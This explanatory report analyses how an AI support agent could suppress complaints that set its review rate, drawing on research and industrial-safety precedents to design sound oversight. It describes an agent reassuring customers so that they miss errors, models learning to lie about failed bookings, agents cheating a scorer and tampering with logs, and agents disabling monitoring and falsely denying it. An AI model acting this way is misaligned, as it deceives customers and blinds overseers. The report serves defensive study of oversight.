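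A fall of four is well within normal weekly variation, but because it persists, a rule that lowers review when average complaints fall will eventually cut review. Correcting for the lag and past review rates doesn't help. If the company still assumes that 30% of harmed customers complain, it will estimate that the agent makes about 36 harmful errors a week, when it actually makes 150. A one-way rule, under which good outcomes alone can't lower review, would prevent the cut, but the company still wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

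The reassurance also harms customers directly, because they get a wrong refund corrected by complaining. The number of harmed customers who stay silent rose from about 34 a week before the update to more than 130 a week after it. A smaller change in the agent's manner would also have hidden the problem, since complaints would have stayed at 114 if the share of harmed customers who complain had fallen only to 11%.

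### Four routes of influence

| Route | In the support company | Does it need intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developers keep the version with the fewest complaints | No |
| Training | Training rewards conversations that customers rate well or don't complain about | No |
| Sampling | The agent's actions affect who gets a survey, who answers it and which cases count as closed | No |
| Reasoning about the rule | The agent works out that fewer complaints lead to less review, and acts on it | Yes, or something close to it |

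Developers who choose between versions by their complaint counts can favour a soothing agent even if the agent has never received any information about complaints. At the ordinary error rate, a soothing manner that cuts the share of harmed customers who complain from 30% to 8% prevents about 10.6 complaints a week, while eliminating every error would prevent 13.9. The change of tone therefore reduces complaints by about three quarters as much as eliminating every error would, and it is far easier to make.

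More data makes complaint counts more likely to favor the reassuring version, even though it makes three times as many errors as the old one. If each version handled 10,000 cases a week, the reassuring one would have fewer complaints in about 60% of single weeks and about 90% of half-year periods.

Training has the same effect but works faster, because it adjusts the agent after many individual conversations instead of choosing between a few finished versions. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update this way.

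An agent can affect which customers are sampled, and this is easy to overlook because the agent may be following a sensible procedure. If the company sends a survey only after the agent marks a case as solved, customers whose cases stay open never receive one. An agent may also pass difficult customers to staff. With the higher error rate and the old complaint habits, the agent's complaint count would fall from 142 to 71 if it passed on half of the customers who would later complain and the company recorded those complaints against the staff. Passing on a difficult case is often right, so the company can't treat every transfer as manipulation.

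Reasoning about the rule is the only route that requires the agent to know or guess that the rule exists. The agent might find the rule in company documents or infer it from changes in its permissions. This route is harder to defend against because the agent could adapt when the company switches metrics.

### Rules that produce their own confirmation

An oversight rule affects the data that the company later uses to judge it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) formalizes a similar problem, in which a model's forecasts change the events they predict. Let D(θ) be the data that appear while model θ is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on D(θ), and the model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social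 Events* (2025) says that a stable model's optimality "cannot be refuted" by the data it induces.

*Performative Prediction* illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point. A forecast of 76.7% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 76.7% of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 90%, even though the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. The average error falls from 0.179 to 0.170 because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A forecaster who wants only a low error would therefore make the coin more predictable, even if the forecast then misstates the coin's bias.

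The support company can get stuck in a situation where it reviews nothing, which is very bad for its customers. At the earlier costs of $2 per review and $400 per error, the break-even error rate is 0.625%. With the reassuring agent, the company's estimate from complaints is 0.36% whatever the review rate, so the company stops reviewing if it follows that estimate. Later complaints again imply 0.36%, which seems to confirm the decision. Errors then cost $60,000 a week. Full review would reduce the total cost to $32,000 a week, including the reviewers' time.

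Repeating the cycle more often wouldn't help, because reaching a stable rule shows only that the rule fits the data it produces. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods that search for a stable point converge on the point with the highest performative risk.

Optimality is a stronger property, but only if the loss measures the right thing. If the company counted complaints as the loss, the optimal agent might be one that discouraged everyone from complaining. This resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that the theory is more than a restatement of that law, because it also concerns how to find models that do well on the data they bring about. For the company, this would mean measuring harm separately under different review rates.

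### How selection can expose a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the people or events they will deal with later. A news recommender meant to predict clicks can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. The paper calls the resulting change in the data *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the predicted crash.

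"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the system's performance score, and *hidden* if the system would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited training. The incentive is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough training and capacity, and *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. An agent that shows no sign of gaming a metric may therefore still have an incentive to do so, and could start if developers change how they train or select it.

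Krueger and colleagues tested a system that had to predict two random numbers. The best prediction for both was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training adjusted the system only for its current error, and the resulting system did not use this trick. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs several systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This could lead systems to use the trick often, although the performance measure had not changed. In a simulated news service, the same method produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests.

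A company that releases a new version every few months and keeps the one with the fewest complaints is also selecting on late outcomes. Its agent may have learned only from individual conversations, so a complaint six weeks later has no effect on training, but it does affect which version the company keeps. Waiting for late outcomes is good statistical practice, but it also lets selection favour any habit that makes them look good.

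Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each system between copies of its environment, so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation. In support work, random assignment would stop a version from benefiting from customers it had calmed in earlier contacts, but the version could still talk a customer out of complaining about the current case.

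### Finding a control incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test that a company can apply before it trains anything. The test uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows show what affects what, from the agent's decision to its reward. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on something, such as a customer's opinion, if its ability to influence that thing matters to the reward under every optimal way of acting. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward.

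The result for the support agent depends on its reward:

| What earns the agent reward | Path through complaints | Possible incentive to influence complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Few complaints | Reply → complaints → reward | Yes |
| Finishing many cases, if reviews slow it down | Reply → complaints → review rate → cases finished → reward | Yes |
| Refunds that experts judge correct | None | No |

If the agent earns reward for few complaints, the diagram has two paths from its reply to that reward. The reply can give a correct refund, which leaves the customer with nothing to complain about, or it can use a reassuring tone that keeps the customer from noticing a mistake. The company wants only the correct refund, but a low complaint count doesn't show which one happened.

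An agent rewarded for finishing many cases is more worrying for the proposal to set review by outcomes. Even if the company never used complaints in training, the oversight rule creates a link between complaints and reward, because complaints determine how often reviewers slow the agent down. An agent trained on single conversations would probably not learn to exploit this link, because the effect comes weeks later. Developers could still select for agents that exploit it if they chose between versions by the number of cases finished over several months.

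If reward depends only on experts' judgements, the agent has no incentive to influence complaints, but it may have one to influence the experts. Everitt and colleagues suggest a related redesign for a recommender. Its designers could replace actual clicks in the reward with the clicks a separate model predicts the user would have made before the recommender affected their opinions. A support company could similarly base its agent's reward on the predicted verdict of a customer who knew the correct refund. This works only if the prediction accurately describes an informed customer and was not learned from customers the agent had already reassured.

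The test shows that an incentive is possible but doesn't measure its strength, and it gives the wrong answer if the diagram omits an arrow. It also doesn't cover side effects. An agent trained only to be polite might discourage complaints without any incentive to do so, and the complaint count would be just as misleading.

### The Oversight Game

In some settings, an agent that benefits from acting more freely can't harm its overseer by doing so. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) prove this for a game between an agent and a human. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks, and the human simultaneously chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human chooses to oversee.

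The main result depends on two assumptions. One is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, which means that a single shared quantity Φ rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes strategy. Each player's value is then Φ plus a separate term that the player can't affect:

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's strategy

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's strategy

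The other is the *ask-burden* assumption that the human's separate term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking in some situation and acts alone. If the agent gains from this change while the human's strategy stays the same, Φ rises by the same amount. Since the human's separate term doesn't fall, the human can't be worse off.

The proof is correct, but the reassuring agent violates its main assumption, that the agent and the company have a shared quantity that rises with both their values. If the agent's reward depends on complaints, it can gain by acting alone and soothing the customer, while each harmful error costs the company's customers $400. The theorem also concerns the value to the human overseer, so its guarantee covers customers only if that value includes the harm they suffer.

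The ask-burden assumption can also fail. The company learns from reviews how often the agent makes mistakes, and the earlier cost calculation suggests that when reviews are infrequent, this information can be worth more than preventing the errors they catch. If Φ leaves out this benefit, the company loses something that Φ doesn't count whenever the agent stops asking.

Overman and Bayati also give a weaker guarantee for players whose rewards are nearly the same. If each player's reward at every step differs from a shared reward by at most κ, a change that benefits the agent can leave the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so if private interests shift each player's reward by up to $1 a step, the guarantee allows the human a loss of up to $400.

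They reasonably present the theorem's assumptions as design requirements. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions and smaller ones for asking and overseeing. In tests on simulated office and household tasks, agents trained this way asked for help in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. But a language model played the human, and the simulation supplied the correct penalties, which a support company doesn't have because it can't see every harmful error.

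### Models trained on simulated user feedback

The most direct evidence about training comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it to get good ratings from users simulated by other models.

In one task that resembles support work, a chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool reports an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. With training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. In other tasks, it learned to encourage harmful habits and agree with extreme political views.

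Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when few users reward bad behaviour. In therapy-like conversations, they made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Standard tests of flattery and toxic language showed no difference between it and the original model. In the support company, 2% would be 200 customers a week. If the agent wronged all of them, a random review of 5% of cases would include about ten, so reviewers would have a good chance of noticing.

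Safety measures helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations, though it improved scores on the standard tests. In the booking task, another language model filtered out training conversations it judged harmful. The chatbot then stopped learning to lie about bookings but still learned to steer users away from making them. The model's written reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so it was not a reliable warning.

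This study shows that a model can learn through training to exploit weaknesses in a rating, even when few users are susceptible. It doesn't show how often real customers would reward such behaviour, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. But they cite an experiment in which models trained on human evaluators' feedback learned to mislead those evaluators.

The simulated users also gave their ratings during the conversation. A real customer would eventually discover the missing ticket, so a simple lie could earn a good immediate rating more easily than it could prevent a complaint six weeks later. A delayed signal can therefore be more trustworthy, though less timely. But delay helps little when the customer never discovers the loss, as with a small underpayment or a trip the agent talked them out of.

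### Incidents involving scores and monitoring in 2026

Several cases from 2026 concern other kinds of oversight, but they show how an agent's training or actions can make a signal less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model mentioned shortcuts less often but kept taking them.

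*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

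The complaint count in the example fails in the same way, because the warnings become rarer while the problem grows. However, Google's finding concerns a model's reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The model did not have to persuade customers, so the finding supports a general caution about training on a warning signal but is little evidence of how easily an agent could suppress complaints.

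In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Within four hours, they found a general way to cheat, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the results. Some tried to tamper with logs. The investigators thought the agents' main aim had been to learn how the scoring worked.

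This incident is the strongest evidence that agents can reason about the system that judges them and try to influence it. But the agents faced an automated scorer in a test where they were trying hard to succeed. The incident doesn't show that a support agent would try to reduce its review rate, or that it could predict how its replies would affect complaints six weeks later.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two incidents in October in which agents disabled monitoring during routine coding work. One agent treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn off alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another removed a program's monitoring while adapting it to match an existing example, then falsely told the user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that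 OpenAI had seen several other cases where agents launched software with monitoring off.

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour and that it might be "benign" over-persistence in completing a task. Whatever the cause, monitoring stopped working, so a company has to protect its records even from agents that aren't trying to escape oversight. Neither case involved user metrics, but both are most relevant to companies whose agents can change the software that collects those metrics.

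### Keeping oversight signals out of training

A company can use complaints only to decide how much human review the agent gets, and not to train it or choose between versions. This removes the direct reward for suppressing complaints. But fewer complaints still lead to fewer reviews, so the agent can still benefit from suppressing them if reviews affect anything else that earns it reward. Developers also need to read complaints to fix mistakes, so they will probably know which version receives fewer, and this could influence which one they choose.

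Training an agent on one signal can change a related signal that developers never train on. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes this effect in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Training that targets only how the answer looks can also make the reasoning look safer, because safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers. Similarly, an agent trained for good ratings may become more reassuring, and reassured customers complain less. The company should therefore choose an oversight signal that does not depend on how the customer feels, such as whether the payment matches the order.

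### Independent collection and restricted access

An independent party can survey a random sample of customers without involving the agent. The agent then can't decide who receives a survey or which cases count as closed, but the survey doesn't change what customers already believe. At the higher error rate, a survey of 1,000 customers would include about 14 with an uncorrected error. If 30% of them knew about the error, about four would report it. If the agent had reassured all but 8% of them, only about one would. The surveyor would learn more by asking customers how much they received and comparing the answers with their orders.

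Independence also depends on access. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of the report on the Hugging Face incident, according to which three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, though the investigators say they noted the redactions that mattered to their conclusions. A support company that hires someone to collect its metrics should let that party choose the sample and publish or report the results without approval from the managers who pay for review.

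The sample rule stops the agent from changing the review rate or the data behind it. The agent should also have no write access to survey lists, case outcomes or logs. If it needs to close a case, it can propose closing it, and separate software can record the request and send the survey anyway. The October incidents suggest that access rules must cover monitoring code as well as data. A program outside the agent's control could check that monitoring is running and stop the agent if it isn't.

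These restrictions prevent direct tampering, but a support agent still has to talk to customers, and what it says can change their answers as effectively as editing the database would.

### Randomised holdouts

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group that the company treats differently to compare results. For example, the old version of the agent could keep handling 1,000 cases a week. Random assignment ensures that the two versions receive similar customers, so a price rise or a seasonal rush affects both. But the old version would receive about 11.4 complaints per 1,000 cases and the reassuring one about 11.0, so even this fair comparison would favour the reassuring version, which is the worse agent.

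A better experiment would vary what customers know by sending a random half of them an automatic message that lists their order and explains how to work out the refund. If the message raised the share of harmed customers who complain from 8% back to 30%, there would be about 142 complaints per 10,000 cases among customers who got the message and 110 among those who didn't. The company would need about four weeks of cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, plus six more weeks for the complaints to arrive.

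This would show that customers were missing errors, rather than that there were fewer errors to notice. However, it can detect only errors that customers can recognise from the message. Some of the extra complaints might come from people who misunderstood the policy, so staff would have to check whether the complaints were justified.

### Undisclosed audits and direct review

In an undisclosed audit, the agent can't tell which cases experts will check. Staff and customers can know that audits happen, as long as the choice of cases stays secret. Secrecy matters most for an agent that reasons about the rule, because it could work carefully only when it expects a check. Habits from selection or training may show up even in announced audits.

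The audits may not stay secret from the agent. If it made no errors in half of the audited cases because it recognised them as audits, experts who read 500 cases would find about three errors a week instead of six. The company would then estimate 75 errors a week when the agent made 150. Audits are much harder for the agent to recognise if they use ordinary cases, chosen at random after it has finished. The company also has to keep the audit results from becoming another target, because developers who repeatedly choose the version with the best audit scores may select one that is good at satisfying the auditors.

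Comparing complaints with direct review is the most useful defence, because direct review measures errors without relying on customers to notice them. In the example, the estimate from complaints is about 36 errors a week, so reviewers who read a random 5% of cases and catch 80% of errors should find one or two. They find about six, which would happen in only about one week in 250 if the estimate were right.

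The company could measure how much the agent has discouraged complaints by repeating the earlier test of complaints against expert audits. Six weeks of audits, at 500 cases a week, would find about 36 errors that reached customers. About 11 of those customers would have complained at the old rate, but only about three would after the update. The company can increase review before finishing this comparison, because the reviewers' count rises immediately.

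Reviewers can be misled too, especially if they read only the agent's account of a case. In the booking experiment, the language model that screened conversations often did not recognise subtle steering as harmful. A person might similarly approve a $40 refund because the agent explained it convincingly. Reviewers need the original order, the payment record and the current policy, and they should work out the correct refund before they read the agent's explanation.

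## Inspection set by past results in industrial safety

Employers and safety regulators have long used past injuries to decide how closely to inspect a workplace. Injury records, like complaints about an AI agent, are made after the harm, depend on someone reporting it, and rarely include the worst accidents. Factories that sample their products have better evidence, because their inspectors see the defects themselves.

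### The Texas City refinery explosion

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. The Chemical Safety Board, a US agency that investigates chemical accidents, urgently recommended an independent review. BP formed and funded an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, reported on all five of BP's US refineries.

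The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers accidents such as slips, trips and falls, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping flammable or toxic substances under control. Serious failures are rare, but a single one can kill many people.

BP had significantly improved its personal safety, but the panel concluded that the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted by the journalist Izundu). The panel also concluded that relying on these figures had helped create a "false sense of confidence" (quoted in Spewing Forth, 2007, a blog on workplace safety).

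A fall on the stairs reveals little about whether a tank is about to overflow. The refinery's own record of explosions would not have helped much either. Suppose a well-run refinery has a 1-in-50 chance of a major explosion each year, and a badly run one has a 1-in-10 chance. The well-run refinery has an 82% chance of going ten years without a major explosion, and the badly run one has a 35% chance. Ten years without one is weak evidence that a refinery is well run.

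The support company would repeat BP's mistake if it took falling complaints about refunds as evidence that its agent could safely delete accounts. It needs evidence about deletions. The Chemical Safety Board asked BP to improve its incident reporting and use new indicators of safety. In a refinery, these could include leaks, failed alarms and overdue repairs. For the support company, the equivalent is the number of wrongful deletions that reviewers stop. Because the sample rule keeps deletions under full review, the company can count these near misses before many customers lose their accounts.

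Texas City may also have had a problem with reporting. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the refinery tied workers' bonuses to low injury and illness rates, and the Baker Panel found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. This doesn't prove that workers hid injuries, and BP would have been using the wrong measure even if the injury figures were accurate.

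### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in about half of US states. In 1982 it set up the Voluntary Protection Programs for sites with good safety systems and injury rates below their industry's average. OSHA exempts these sites from routine inspections, but still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker complaint.

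This is a close precedent for giving an agent less review when its outcomes look good, but OSHA also inspects each site before admitting it. Three to five people typically spend about four days there, checking the injury records, interviewing staff and walking through the plant. OSHA then revisits sites in the top "Star" tier every three to five years.

GAO (2009) found in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* that sites could keep the exemption after their results had turned bad. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 of the sites. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate deaths. Five others went on one-year conditional status, five withdrew voluntarily, and OSHA had not finished investigating the remaining three. One site kept its Star status despite seven serious violations connected with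 a death.

High injury rates didn't reliably end the exemption either. In 2007, 12% of the sites had at least one three-year average rate above their industry's average. One site reported a rate of 10.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, compared with an industry average of 2.4. OSHA's national office did not check whether its regional offices were following up on such cases.

The regional offices also had a reason to be lenient. OSHA gave them yearly targets for admitting new sites, and the programme grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. After a death at a site, the regional administrator could choose whether to recommend that the site stay in the programme. A company that sets targets for how much work its agent does without review would give its managers a similar reason to be lenient. The sample rule therefore makes full review automatic after one confirmed case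 of serious harm.

These findings don't show that the exemption made anyone less safe, because nobody had properly compared the exempt sites with similar ones outside the programme. OSHA pointed out that participants reported injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but sites needed low rates to join, so this comparison can't show what the programme achieved. OSHA had also commissioned a study of the programme's effects, but only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody validated their answers.

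### Pressure to report fewer injuries

GAO also doubted the reported rates. In a sample of 184 sites, it compared the rates sites had reported with those OSHA noted during its visits, where data were available. The two differed at 35% of these sites. One site had reported a rate of zero when the correct figure was 1.7. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries, though a discrepancy can also be an honest mistake.

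In its 2012 report, GAO estimated that 22% of US manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose potential clients had asked for their injury rates had such a scheme, compared with 13% of the others. Large manufacturers were also more likely to have one, so company size may explain part of the difference.

GAO found only one study that tested whether these rewards suppress injury reports, a survey of nurses, and it found no effect. The survey relied on what nurses said about reporting, which may differ from what they did. Several experts GAO interviewed still thought such rewards could discourage reporting, especially when a whole team loses its bonus because one member reports an injury. A separate study at a large retail chain found evidence that drug tests after accidents may discourage reports of minor injuries that are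 easy to hide.

In August 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009) ordered OSHA's regional offices to tighten the way they ran the programme. In 2011, OSHA banned participants from rewarding workers for low injury rates. Officials in one region estimated that almost 20% of their sites were not complying.

An agent can discourage complaints in the ways described in the previous section, even though the support company doesn't pay its customers to keep quiet. In both cases, the people who produce the record benefit when it looks good. OSHA's main inspection programme guards against this by treating a suspiciously good record as a reason to inspect. According to EHS Today's *OSHA Updates Inspection Program*, the 2025 rules allow inspectors to select sites with high or rising injury rates, sites with rates markedly below their industry's average, and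 sites that failed to submit a report.

A support company could similarly read more cases when complaints fall unusually low. But this would have done little about the reassuring agent in the previous section, because complaints about it barely fell.

### What randomised inspections achieved

Inspectors often visit a workplace after someone has been hurt, which makes it hard to tell whether inspections prevent injuries. Injuries are likely to fall after an unusually bad year even if the inspection has no effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying inspections that California's regulator had assigned at random. It compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

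Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, according to the researchers' own summary in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). This is good evidence that inspections work, but it doesn't show that past injuries are a good way to choose where to inspect, because the regulator chose these workplaces at random.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme that did choose workplaces by their injuries. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting worked roughly like this:

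1. Each year, OSHA asked 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries for the previous year's injury figures.
2. The following year, it put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 with the next-highest rates on a secondary list.
3. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones it would visit.

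The random choice in step 3 made it possible to measure the effect of inspections among workplaces that all had bad records. The study used lists from 2001 to 2010, with 6,977 cases where the software chose a workplace for inspection and 9,164 where it did not. Over roughly the next five years, the chosen workplaces had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries (those that cause days away from work) than the others.

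That figure understates the effect of an inspection, because by the end of the period inspectors had visited only 78% of the chosen workplaces and had also visited 28% of the others. After adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

The size of the effect is less certain than the 9% estimate makes it appear. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, inspected workplaces had 4% fewer serious injuries over four years, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. This result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The analysis did not adjust for visits to workplaces that the software had not chosen.

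Inspections look worthwhile on either estimate. The researchers value a serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 of them is worth about $43,000, while an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

### One year of injuries or four

By the time OSHA used the injury figures to choose workplaces, they were about two years old, and they covered only one year. Johnson and colleagues estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved if OSHA had chosen differently. Their results appear in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024):

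| How OSHA could have chosen workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest benefit from inspection predicted by machine learning | 2.2 times as many |

Simply using a longer record therefore provided most of the gain, and managers can explain that rule more easily than a machine-learning model.

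An invented example shows why a longer injury record helps a regulator find dangerous workplaces. Suppose 900 ordinary workplaces average four serious injuries each per year, 100 dangerous ones average eight, and the regulator can inspect 60. In a given year, about 60 workplaces will have nine or more injuries, but 19 of them will be ordinary ones that had bad luck. Over four years, about 60 will have 31 or more injuries, and almost all of those will be dangerous.

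| Rule for choosing about 60 workplaces | Dangerous workplaces among them | Chance of choosing a workplace that became dangerous a year ago |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 injuries last year | 41 | 41% |
| At least 31 injuries in four years | 59 | 1% |

As the last column shows, a workplace that was ordinary for three years and then became dangerous has little chance of reaching the four-year threshold. Averaging therefore works well for finding workplaces that have long been dangerous, but badly for detecting a sudden change.

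The study's gains are also estimates from past data, since OSHA did not try the alternative rules. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, but the study measured success by the number of injuries prevented, so some of the improvement may come from choosing larger workplaces, where one inspection can protect more people.

A new rule could also create problems by changing how employers behave. Johnson and colleagues looked for this around the existing thresholds, where a slightly higher injury rate raised the chance of an inspection by about 30 percentage points. Workplaces did not cluster just below the thresholds, as they would if many had adjusted their figures to avoid inspection. The thresholds usually changed every year and applied to injuries from two years earlier, so employers would have struggled to aim for them. This test can't detect employers who under-report injuries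 regardless of the threshold.

Even an accurate average covers only harm that has already happened. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* criticises targeting by injury rate alone because it sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules. Such targeting also misses firms that report inaccurately or have dangerous conditions that have not yet caused serious harm. Texas City had such conditions before its disaster.

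### How an AI agent differs from a workplace

Two-year-old injury figures are useful to OSHA because a factory's machinery and management usually change slowly, but a support agent can change overnight. If the company replaces the model every four months, its agent will go through six versions and handle more than a million cases in two years, so a good record from two years ago would be weak evidence about the current version.

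The support company also gets evidence much faster than OSHA does. Workplaces that were on OSHA's lists but that the software didn't choose averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year, or about 14 in three years. At a 5% review rate, the company receives about 14 complaints a week from customers harmed by the agent's errors, so it can average over weeks instead of years.

The average should restart whenever the company changes the agent. Suppose an update triples the error rate, and weekly complaints eventually rise from 114 to 142. A four-week total with only one week of cases from after the update would rise from 456 to 484. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. Four weeks of cases from the new version would produce about 568 complaints, which would be very unlikely without a real change.

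OSHA also uses injury records to choose which of thousands of workplaces to inspect, while the support company has only one agent. OSHA's choice is more like the company's division of reviews between types of case, such as complicated refunds and delivery questions. Differences between these types may last for months, so averaging over time can help to find them. But the overall review rate has to respond to sudden changes, which are hard to detect with long averages.

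An OSHA inspector can get an employer to fix a hazard that would have injured people for years, but a reviewer who corrects one of an agent's refunds protects one customer, unless the company also fixes the cause of the mistake. The 9% reduction in injuries therefore does not show how much harm more review of an agent would prevent.

The company can, however, copy the random selection that made it possible to evaluate OSHA's programme. In the running example, it handles 1,000 complicated refunds a week, 3.2% of which contain a harmful error. Suppose software picks half of these refunds at random for review. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, about 12 in every 1,000 reviewed cases will lead to a complaint, compared with 19 in every 1,000 unreviewed cases.

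About nine weeks of cases would give the company an 80% chance of detecting this difference, although it would have to wait another six weeks for the last complaints. If the two groups complained equally often, the company would have reason to suspect that its reviewers were missing the errors customers notice. This test uses the agent's real mistakes rather than seeded errors, so reviewers can't do well by recognising planted cases.
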